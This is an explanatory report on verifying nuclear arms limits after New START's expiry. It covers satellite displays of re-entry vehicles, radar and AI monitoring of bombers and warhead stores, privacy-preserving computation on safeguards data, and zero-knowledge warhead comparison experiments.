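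When inspectors visited a missile base, the host told them how many re-entry vehicles were on each missile. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted for themselves. By 2020, the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*. They agreed to pause inspections that year because of COVID-19. Russia blocked their return in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty six months later.

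Without this information, US officials could still judge whether Russia was greatly exceeding the limits, but not whether it was slightly over them. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expressed "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits in 2024, but said it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number at times. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), a US think tank, objected that the government could hardly call the excess small if it could no longer monitor compliance. The objection has some force, because Russia could add hundreds of warheads to its existing missiles without building anything. But that would take many loading operations, and satellites would have a good chance of detecting some of them.

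New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no binding limits have replaced it. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the United States never formally answered a Russian offer to observe the treaty's limits for another year. Russia then said it would respect them for as long as the United States did. On 19 November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement included no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). It also set no timetable for the dialogue, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

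Morić and Korda would keep New START's limits and restart the data exchanges and notifications. Their agreement could be a treaty or an informal understanding. In 2010 the US Senate insisted that further arms reduction agreements be treaties, but a president may be able to make non-binding commitments without its approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026).

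### From declaration to count at one missile base

Suppose Russia declares that a missile in one of its silos carries four re-entry vehicles. Under the proposal, the United States could check this roughly as follows:

1. Russia declares the number, type and location of its deployed missiles and warheads, and reports any changes.
2. The United States chooses a silo and a time when its satellites will pass. It names the missile too late for Russia to change what the missile carries.
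3. A Russian crew opens the silo door during an overpass so that analysts can see whether there is a missile inside.
4. The crew removes the missile's front section and uncovers the re-entry vehicles. They stay at the silo, under a soft sheet if they need protection from the weather, until a satellite arrives.
5. Analysts count the re-entry vehicles in the picture and compare the number with the declaration.

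Between displays, inspectors would use satellites to look for crews loading missiles. Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, estimated in 2000 that loading a Russian SS-18 missile takes about 12 hours. The work requires cranes and support vehicles, which are visible in commercial satellite images. But satellite orbits are predictable, so a crew could load a missile between passes unless inspectors got pictures more often than every 12 hours.

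| Question | What a display could confirm | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a missile in the silo? | Something that looks like a missile is there, or the silo looks empty | Whether the missile is a dummy, or a cover hides a real one |
| How many re-entry vehicles does it carry? | The number on display | Whether the crew removed any before the satellite arrived |
| Do they contain nuclear warheads? | Only the maximum number of warheads | Which re-entry vehicles are decoys |
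| What do the other missiles carry? | Nothing directly | Whether their loads match the declaration |

New START counted every re-entry vehicle on a missile, whatever was inside, so inspectors had little need to tell real warheads from dummies. A state that added dummies would only use up its own limit. Dummies would be a serious problem if an agreement required states to dismantle warheads, because a state could hand over fakes and keep the real ones. Inspectors would then need a way to confirm that a warhead was real without learning its design.

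The time before the overpass is a bigger weakness. New START let inspectors watch the front section during transport, so nobody could remove a re-entry vehicle on the way to the counting room. A satellite in low orbit can view a site for only a few minutes at a time. Morić and Korda would keep the front section at the silo, which helps, but a crew might still remove a re-entry vehicle under a tent before the satellite arrived. They suggest fixed cameras for monitoring warhead stores, and a camera could also help at the silo if the host allowed one.

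Counting also requires very sharp pictures. A re-entry vehicle half a metre across at the base would cover about 2 pixels in the sharpest commercial images and about 20 in an image with 10-centimetre pixels. Outside analysts worked out that US spy satellites can take pictures at least that sharp after President Trump posted one in 2019. Morić and Korda think pictures from such satellites could probably show whether a silo was loaded, but they could not tell from a commercial picture of a submarine with its hatches open whether five bumps were missile canisters or protective water seals.

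Their appendix includes a table from a 1996 US government brief that makes counting look even harder. It lists a resolution of 3 centimetres for describing nuclear weapon components, a level of analysis that includes counting equipment. The table is old and does not deal specifically with re-entry vehicles on display, but it suggests that counting them might be difficult even with a spy satellite unless the host helped, for instance by using contrasting colours.

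Each display covers one missile, so the chance of catching a violation depends on how many displays there are. Suppose a state has 300 missiles and 30 of them carry more re-entry vehicles than it declared. Ten random checks a year, the most that New START allowed for deployed missiles, would have a 66% chance of including at least one of the 30. Twenty would have an 89% chance. Morić and Korda think states might accept more checks than under New START, because a satellite disturbs a base less than a team of inspectors does. But if only 3 missiles carried too many re-entry vehicles, even 20 checks would have a 19% chance of including one.

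The two sides could avoid counting re-entry vehicles by assigning a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. Satellites would then only have to count missiles. But the number is hard to choose. If a missile can carry ten warheads but usually carries four, counting it as ten would use up part of the limit on six warheads that are usually not there, while counting it as four would let a side add six more that nobody would check for.

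### What AI and radar would do

Bombers are easier to monitor than missiles in silos because they often stand in the open. Morić and Korda propose using radar satellites to watch air bases in any weather and an AI program to detect, classify and count the nuclear bombers. They illustrate this with 2020 radar images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base. When the sky cleared, an optical satellite would read a code painted on each aircraft, and inspectors would check that the bomber was where its owner had declared it.

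Mobile missile launchers could carry codes too, or simpler marks that the owner removed when a launcher left on patrol. A cheating state might paint the same code on two launchers and show them on different days. Inspectors could prevent this by asking to see all the launchers at a base during the same overpass, and at several bases at once if they had enough satellites.

A treaty count has to be almost exact, which is hard for a detector to achieve. If a program recognizes each bomber 98% of the time, it would miss at least one on a third of satellite passes over a base with 20 bombers. Comparing several passes would catch some of these misses, but a bomber under a shelter might be invisible on every pass. Accuracy measured on aircraft parked in the open would therefore be a poor guide to how well the program could find hidden ones.

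Developers would need many labelled radar images of each aircraft to train such a program. An aircraft appears on radar as a cluster of bright points that changes with the satellite's angle, so the images would have to cover different angles, as well as snow and nearby vehicles. They would also have to include similar aircraft that carry no nuclear weapons. For example, the nuclear-capable American B-52 has a fin on each side that the conventional version lacks, but the fins are only about 30 centimetres long, or one pixel in the sharpest commercial images. A painted code would therefore be much more reliable than a better model.

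The agreement would produce labelled images for training AI. Each time an optical satellite image showed a bomber's code, analysts would know which aircraft appeared in a radar image taken around the same time. Sixty bombers seen once a week would provide about 3,000 labelled images a year. However, the host would decide how its aircraft looked during the displays, and a program trained only on neatly parked, marked bombers might miss an unmarked one under netting. Developers would also need to test the program on images from ordinary days.

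Morić and Korda also want to use radar to detect traffic at warhead stores. New START did not let inspectors enter these stores, and it did not cover shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000. A radar satellite records the strength of each echo and its phase, the point the returning wave has reached in its cycle. If the ground rises 1 millimetre towards the satellite, the wave's round trip is 2 millimetres shorter, which shifts the phase of a 3-centimetre wave by 24 degrees.

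When a lorry disturbs a sandy road, the phases change irregularly, and the two images no longer match along its tracks. This method revealed the tracks of military vehicles near Yelnya in Russia before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Morić and Korda suggest that states cover access roads with compacted sand or lay metal chains across them, so that any traffic leaves a clear trace. States could also put concrete blocks in front of the gates, which would force anyone removing weapons to bring heavy equipment. AI software would alert inspectors to unusual activity.

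Rain and snow also change the ground, so the software would need examples of bad weather and routine maintenance to keep false alarms down. As at the Isfahan tunnels, even a correct alert would not show what a lorry had carried. Morić and Korda accept that satellites could miss the movement of a few weapons. Before satellites took over, this part of their plan would also need some inspectors to visit sites that a state had declared empty.

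Better software would probably help most at the warhead stores, where there would be many images to compare and the changes would be subtle. It would add little to the missile displays, because a person could count the re-entry vehicles in a sharp picture within minutes.

### Objections and replies

A state could keep undeclared weapons elsewhere, but Morić and Korda reply that new silos are very hard to hide. A silo for an American Minuteman missile is about 24 metres deep, and digging one produced around 1,100 cubic metres of earth. States assemble mobile launchers, submarines and bombers in a few well-known buildings, which satellites can watch. A secret warhead store would be easier to hide, but one large enough to matter militarily would probably need fences and bunkers that analysts could recognize.

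The State Department's experience only partly supports this confidence. Almost five years after the last inspections, officials judged that Russia had made no large-scale violation, and Morić and Korda cite that judgement as evidence that remote monitoring works. But the department also wrote that the treaty's checks had supplied information that satellites and other intelligence "are not able to provide on their own". It added that the risk of discovery during an inspection could deter false declarations. US officials also had years of earlier inspections to compare with, and that baseline becomes less useful as it ages. New data exchanges would update it, but inspectors would not visit to confirm the data.

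Cloud could delay the counting of re-entry vehicles, because the counting depends on optical satellites. If cloud hid a base on half of all passes and each pass were independent, three attempts in a row would fail one time in eight. In practice cloud can last for days, and the host might not want to leave a missile out of service until the sky cleared.

Government satellites take the sharpest pictures, but publishing them can reveal what the satellites can do. Commercial pictures are easier to publish, which Morić and Korda count as a reason for states to join, since a state could expose a violator without giving away secrets. But Russia could hardly depend on American companies that withhold images at their government's request. Both sides would also need a promise that nobody would interfere with their satellites. Treaties have included such promises since 1972 (Gleason 2020), but New START's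 lapsed when the treaty expired.

Other countries' satellites could also photograph an open missile. To reduce this risk, Morić and Korda would keep the display short and its time and place secret. They also argue that a satellite could not measure a re-entry vehicle's dimensions. This is doubtful, because a picture with 10-centimetre pixels could probably give the length of a two-metre object to within about 10%. A stronger argument is that the United States has already published much clearer photographs of its re-entry vehicles.

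The biggest obstacle is getting governments to agree. The proposal is meant to work around Russia's opposition to inspections, but Russia also stopped sending data and notifications, which did not require anyone to enter a base. In December 2024 it declined to provide information that might have eased American concerns about its warhead numbers. The United States wants the next agreement to cover all Russian nuclear weapons and to address China's growing arsenal. Keeping New START's limits would achieve neither, although monitoring the warhead stores would be a step towards covering shorter-range weapons.

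China has traditionally refused to join arms control talks until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. President Xi did not repeat this condition in a statement released before the Shenzhen meeting, but one omission is weak evidence of a new policy. Morić and Korda hope that a non-binding arrangement might attract China because it would be easier to join and leave.

States have accepted some displays before. According to the Heritage Foundation's *New START*, the 1991 START I treaty required cooperative measures, but its replacement, New START, dropped them. New START still required a state that scrapped a bomber to leave the cut-up aircraft in the open for at least 60 days. Opening a working missile at a rival's request is a much bigger concession than displaying a scrapped bomber.

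A state that joined could still refuse a particular display. Morić and Korda consider a refusal to cooperate or explain a better sign of cheating than anything inspectors usually find. But that sign can be ambiguous. After 2022, Russia refused inspections, data and consultations, yet US officials suspected it of exceeding the warhead limit by only a small number, if at all.

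## Training and checking without seeing the secret data

If Russia opened its missile silos, the United States might be able to count the re-entry vehicles on a missile, but the count would not show whether any of them contained a nuclear warhead. A measurement precise enough to show that could also reveal how Russia builds its warheads. The IAEA has a milder version of this problem because its confidentiality rules keep inspection records from outside researchers who could help analyse them. The three main ways around such restrictions are to replace the secret data with artificial data, to compute on the real data without reading them, and to design a measurement that reveals only whether an item passed.

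### Artificial accounting records

IAEA staff make artificial records by fitting a decision tree to the agency's historic data, as Brayfindley, Cormon and Norman explain in *The Nuclear Solar System* (2022). The tree sorts records with a series of questions, such as whether a shipment came from a reactor and whether it weighed more than 100 kilograms, until each group contains similar records. In the usual version of the method, the software then creates an artificial shipment record by following the questions to a group and drawing values from it.

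Before fitting the tree, the agency removes details that could identify the source of a record. It also adjusts the tree to keep real data out of the artificial set. A tree that kept splitting until each group held one record would copy the originals, so the groups probably have to be fairly large. Large groups protect unusual plants but also make their patterns harder to see. If only three shipments in the archive followed an odd pattern and every group had to contain at least 50, those three would be grouped with at least 47 ordinary ones, which would hide the pattern.

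Mummah (2025), a doctoral dissertation, needed no confidential records. Mummah extended Cyclus, a program that simulates the movement of nuclear material from mine to disposal, and used it to create a small set of fictional countries. A second tool turns each simulation into accounting reports in the exact format that real states use. Developers can make a fictional country divert some uranium and then correctly label which reports are false. The real archive may lack such labels.

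Early tests by Brayfindley and colleagues showed that the IAEA's artificial records matched the distributions and trends in the real ones. A model that does well on the artificial records can still do badly on real ones, because even small differences between them matter. Suppose a model flags any shipment where the shipper's reported weight and the receiver's measured weight differ by more than 0.5 kilograms. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2 kilograms in the artificial data when no material is missing, the model will wrongly flag about 12 shipments in 1,000. If the standard deviation in the real data is 0.3 kilograms, it will wrongly flag about 96 in 1,000.

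Artificial violations are harder to simulate realistically than artificial measurement errors. A model trained on artificial violations learns to detect the kinds of cheating its developers thought of and may miss others. But if a state diverted material years ago and nobody noticed, a decision tree fitted to the real archives would treat the diversion as normal bookkeeping.

Artificial images need similar checks. *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards* describes how a team at Sandia produced its images in rounds, using validation experiments to improve them. For accounting records, agency staff could run a finished model on the real archive and tell its developers only the error rates. This would expose a bad model, but the developers might struggle to fix it because they could not see the records it got wrong.

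### Computing on data that stay private

Privacy-preserving machine learning lets developers use real records without reading them. *Considerations for using Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Techniques for Safeguards*, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory published in 2020, surveys the main methods. Most research on these methods concerns medicine and finance.

| Method | How it works | What stays hidden, and from whom | Main cost |
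|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes | The raw data, from the developer and the other owners | The changes can leak details of the data |
| Secure multiparty computation | Several parties calculate a result from random-looking pieces of the data | Each party's data, from the others | Heavy communication, and a risk of collusion |
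| Homomorphic encryption | A server calculates with encrypted numbers | The data and the result, from the server | Much slower calculation and much larger files |
| Differential privacy | The developer adds random noise during training | Whether a given record was in the training data, from users of the model | Lower accuracy |

With federated learning, three nuclear plants could train a camera-review model together while keeping their footage on site. If the plants calculated changes of +0.2, +0.5 and −0.1 to one of the model's internal numbers, a central computer would average these and change the number by +0.2. The plants would have to label their own footage, since nobody else could see it. The Oak Ridge survey warns of an attack that can reconstruct private training data from the shared model, and adding noise to hide individual records does not reliably stop it.

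A recent trial shows that the basic arrangement can work with sensitive data. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) describes a prototype that trains one model on data at Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the three US nuclear weapons laboratories. But all three work for the same government. Rival states would have much more reason to worry about what their changes to the model reveal, or to send false ones.

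Secure multiparty computation often relies on secret sharing. Suppose three plant operators regard the amount of uranium scrap they produce as a trade secret, and an inspector needs only the total. Operator A has 12 kilograms, B has 7 and C has 5. Each operator splits its figure into three random-looking shares, and the last two digits of their sum give the figure. For example, A's shares are 45, 80 and 87, which add up to 212, and the last two digits are 12.

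| | Secret figure | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 12 | 45 | 80 | 87 |
| Operator B | 7 | 31 | 64 | 12 |
| Operator C | 5 | 90 | 38 | 77 |
| Sum, last two digits | 24 | 66 | 82 | 76 |

Each operator keeps one share of its own figure and sends the other two to its partners. It then adds up the three shares it holds and publishes the last two digits of the sum. The inspector adds the published numbers, 66, 82 and 76, to get 224, and again keeps only the last two digits, which gives a total of 24 kilograms. The inspector cannot work out any operator's figure from the published numbers.

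If B and C share their figures, however, they can subtract 7 and 5 from the total and discover A's 12. Better encryption would not prevent this, because they need only the total and their own figures. The method also does not check what the operators enter. If A enters 9 instead of 12, the total comes to 21 and nothing looks wrong. Training a neural network this way is also much slower than adding three numbers, because the computers must keep exchanging messages.

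Homomorphic encryption lets a single server calculate with data it cannot read. For example, the owner encrypts the numbers 2 and 3, the server adds the encrypted versions, and the owner decrypts the answer, 5. An IAEA analyst could in principle use an outside company's model this way without revealing to the company which laboratory looked suspicious.

Working on encrypted data takes much more storage and computation. According to the Oak Ridge survey, 1 megabyte of data can grow to 16 gigabytes under one type of encryption. An early system called CryptoNets took 250 seconds to run a small neural network, though by handling many inputs at once it could classify about 59,000 images of handwritten digits an hour. At that rate, it would need 52 days to process the 74 million pictures that the IAEA's cameras might take in a year, and surveillance pictures would take longer because they are far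 larger than images of single digits. A later version was ten times as fast, but a large language model would need vastly more computation than either system.

Homomorphic encryption also relies on a mathematical problem remaining hard to solve. If somebody found a fast solution, a rival could read an encrypted file it had stored decades earlier, which matters for weapons designs that stay in use that long. Secret sharing avoids this risk, as long as the parties do not pool their shares.

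Differential privacy protects the training data from people who use the finished model. They can sometimes work out whether a particular record was in the data, so developers add noise to limit the influence of any one record. In verification, the training data may include only a handful of confirmed violations, and the noise that hides each of them could also stop the model learning from them. Partners may also disagree about how much noise to add. Oak Ridge National Laboratory notes that the usual methods apply the strictest partner's standard to everyone, and its researchers have developed a version that allows different standards for different groups.

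Another option is a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor that decrypts and processes data where the rest of the computer can't reach it. It is usually faster than homomorphic encryption, but researchers have found several ways to extract information from Intel's version. Russia might also hesitate to trust an American chip with its secrets.

In 2020 most of the software for these methods was suitable only for research. *Enabling Computation on Sensitive Data in International Safeguards with Privacy-Preserving Encryption Techniques* adds that earlier proposals for safeguards had been hard to put into practice because plant operators considered the necessary data sensitive. Operators may need a lot of persuading that a method protects their secrets before they let anyone try it on their data.

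### How to check a warhead without learning its design

If a treaty required states to dismantle warheads, inspectors would have to tell real ones from fakes. They could check agreed attributes, such as whether an object contains more than a certain amount of plutonium, but the owner would know what a fake needed to pass. Alternatively, inspectors could compare each object with a template, a warhead of the same type that they already believe is genuine.

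Either approach can use an information barrier, a device that measures the warhead, hides the data and shows only a green or red light. The warhead's owner, known as the host, needs to be sure that the device is not secretly recording the design, while the inspectors need to be sure that the host has not rigged it to show green. Satisfying both is very hard. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, point out that a modern chip may contain millions of parts far too small to see in an X-ray image. Other researchers have proposed using computers from the 1980s, whose chips are simpler.

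*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a measurement that never records the secret. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An earlier paper by the three, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, explained the idea with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and secretly puts the same large, random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that they match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair. If Bob counts 640 marbles in each, he can be fairly confident that the bags were equal, but he does not know how many of the 640 came from a bag.

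For warheads, neutrons take the place of marbles. A beam of neutrons passes through the object and hits a row of detectors, which are tubes of gel in which some of the neutrons leave visible bubbles. A dense part of the warhead blocks more neutrons and leaves fewer bubbles behind it, so the pattern would normally reveal the design. The method hides it as follows:

1. The host and the inspectors agree on a total number of bubbles for each detector, say 1,200.
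2. In private, the host gives each detector a head start. If a real warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 700 bubbles at one position, the host preloads that detector with 500.
3. The inspectors choose the angle of the warheads, and decide at random which set of preloaded detectors goes with the template and which with the object under test.
4. Both sides watch the exposure and count the bubbles. If the object matches the template, every detector shows about 1,200.

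If the object is a fake that makes 900 bubbles at that position, the detector will show about 1,400. A count of 1,200 typically varies by about 35 at random, so the extra 200 would stand out.

A dishonest host could prepare one detector with only 300 bubbles, so that the fake also reaches 1,200. The random choice in step 3 is meant to prevent this. If the inspectors put that detector behind the template, it will show 1,000, and the fake will show 1,400 on the other detector. With one template and one fake, the host has an even chance of escaping detection in each round, or about 3% over five rounds. With more objects, the first round is more likely to expose the cheating. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) calculates that a host who presented nine fakes alongside one template would escape detection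 19% of the time, if the measurement missed a mismatch 10% of the time.

The method protects the secret data only if the host is honest and careful. When the totals differ from 1,200, they begin to reveal the pattern underneath. This gives the host another reason not to cheat, but a careless preload could also leak information about a real warhead.

### Laboratory tests of warhead checks

The 2014 results came from calculations, but two years later Philippe and colleagues tried the method on blocks of aluminium and steel, using seven detectors with about 1,200 bubbles in each. An object identical to the template passed, and the inspectors' data looked like random variation. The test clearly exposed three fakes: one with the blocks swapped from left to right, one with an extra steel block and one with a steel block missing. The fourth, which had one aluminium block in place of steel, was harder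 to catch. An identical object would produce a difference that large about once in 77 tests, so the fake would have passed if the two sides had agreed to reject only results expected at most once in 100 tests. More bubbles or repeated tests would make such a fake easier to detect.

Fast neutrons have a more basic weakness. They pass through different isotopes of the same element in much the same way, so a host might replace weapons-grade plutonium with a less valuable kind. In *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017) used gamma rays instead, because each isotope absorbs and re-emits them at its own energies. After passing through the object, the beam hit a foil containing secret amounts of the same materials, and the detectors measured only the gamma rays coming from the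 foil. Inspectors could compare two readings but could not easily separate the object's effect from the foil's.

The experiment used a plate of depleted uranium between layers of plastic as the genuine object, and the fakes contained lead. The fakes differed from the template by 4.6 to 10.7 times the expected random error. The lowest figure came from a fake in which lead replaced only half the uranium. A genuine object differed by 1.7 times, below the alarm threshold of 3. Each measurement took about an hour. Real warheads are thicker, and Vavrek and colleagues estimate that even a dedicated facility costing about $5 million would need up to five hours for the hardest design they considered. The method is also not fully zero-knowledge, because inspectors see the foil's readings as well as the final answer.

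In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, Engel and Danagoulian (2019) cut the time to about five minutes per object by using slower neutrons, which also distinguish isotopes. Their template was a cylinder of molybdenum and tungsten. A box with the same thickness of each metal looked identical from the front, but did not match the template when they turned it by 45 or 90 degrees. But explosives block most slow neutrons, so the host would first have to take the warhead apart and remove its plutonium core.

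Two more recent projects have brought the equipment closer to what an inspection would need. Sandia National Laboratories has built a neutron imager that uses a patterned mask to compare two objects directly. Counts outside agreed limits indicate that the objects differ. Sandia had already tested the approach on two identical half-spheres of plutonium dioxide, according to its *Overcoming the trust barrier in nuclear weapons verification measurements*. In *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025) report 20 laboratory trials in which matching objects set off false alarms about as often as predicted. The team judged that non-matching objects set off alarms often enough to encourage states to comply with a treaty.

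Kowitt and colleagues, at MIT and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, removed the computer from the slow-neutron method. Their circuit has about 500 simple parts, such as resistors and transistors, each big enough to X-ray or take apart. Only 15 of them carry the raw signal. The circuit counts neutrons in two short time windows, one in which uranium-235 absorbs many of the neutrons and one in which it absorbs few. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a gap of six times the expected error.

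This result uses only data from the two days when the neutron source was stable. The objects were flat sheets at opposite extremes of enrichment, so the experiment provides little evidence about subtler fakes. The team has not yet tested the circuit on plutonium or on objects with the wrong shape.

None of these tests depended much on AI, because a simple statistical test can compare two sets of counts. Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, give AI a bigger role. They propose a neural network, trained on simulated measurements, that would recognize a warhead without a template. A template works only for warheads of the same design, so the network could spare inspectors from finding a genuine example of every type. But it could perform worse on real warheads if the simulations are unrealistic, and outsiders cannot check how realistic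 they are. The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025) reports that the team withheld the warhead data as classified, and that the project had cleared only the first of several steps. Rival governments would also want to examine the finished network, and doing so might reveal something about the Chinese designs used to train it.

### Consent, equipment and genuine objects

Kowitt and colleagues note that no state has yet tried to verify the dismantlement of another state's nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement. The warhead methods have therefore never been used under a treaty. Artificial accounting records are closer to practical use, but they help people develop methods rather than provide evidence about any state.

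| Method | Example | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial accounting records | The IAEA gives them to outside contributors and uses them in training | Working use, in support of safeguards |
| Federated learning | One model for three US weapons laboratories | Prototype, outside treaty verification |
| Zero-knowledge comparison with bubble detectors | Philippe and colleagues' metal blocks | Laboratory |
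| Direct comparison of two neutron sources | Sandia's 20 trials | Laboratory |
| Information barrier without a computer | Kowitt and colleagues' uranium sheets | Laboratory |

Researchers have also applied encrypted computation to warhead checks. *A Software-Based Information Barrier for Nuclear Arms Control* (Negus, Goss and colleagues, 2024) describes a Sandia prototype that measures a mock warhead and records only encrypted data, which inspectors can analyse later at a place of their choice.

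All of these methods need the owner's consent. Federated learning might let outsiders train models on the CTBTO's archive despite vDEC's ban on redistribution, because the recordings would stay in Vienna. But member states would have to let outside code run there. The IAEA would have to decide whether changes to a model trained on confidential footage were themselves confidential. The methods could not replace measurements that inspectors were unable to take in Iran.

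These methods could still make consent easier to obtain. Daley worries that states will share less as AI learns more from their data. Kowitt and colleagues' circuit discards everything outside its two time windows, so even a much better model could not extract a warhead's design from the few numbers that remain. But if inspectors later suspected a kind of fake that the test was not designed to catch, they could not go back and analyze the discarded data with a better model.

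Both sides also have to trust the equipment. Kowitt and colleagues adopt Engel and Danagoulian's approach, in which the inspectors supply several copies of the device and the host takes all but two apart to look for hidden parts. If the inspectors had tampered with two of ten copies, the chance that both would escape being taken apart would be 1 in 45. If they had tampered with only one, the chance would be 1 in 5, and a hidden recorder might not affect the results enough for anyone to notice. The host would also have to check the detector, cables and power supply, which Kowitt and colleagues leave for future work.

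The hardest requirement to meet may be obtaining a genuine template. A comparison shows only that two objects are alike, so two identical fakes would pass. The usual proposal is for inspectors to arrive unannounced at a missile base and choose a warhead from a deployed missile, on the assumption that a state would not deploy many fakes. They would then have to follow the warhead to the test site and keep it under seal between inspections. Vavrek and colleagues call the choice of template an open question, because answering it requires classified knowledge of how a country handles its warheads.
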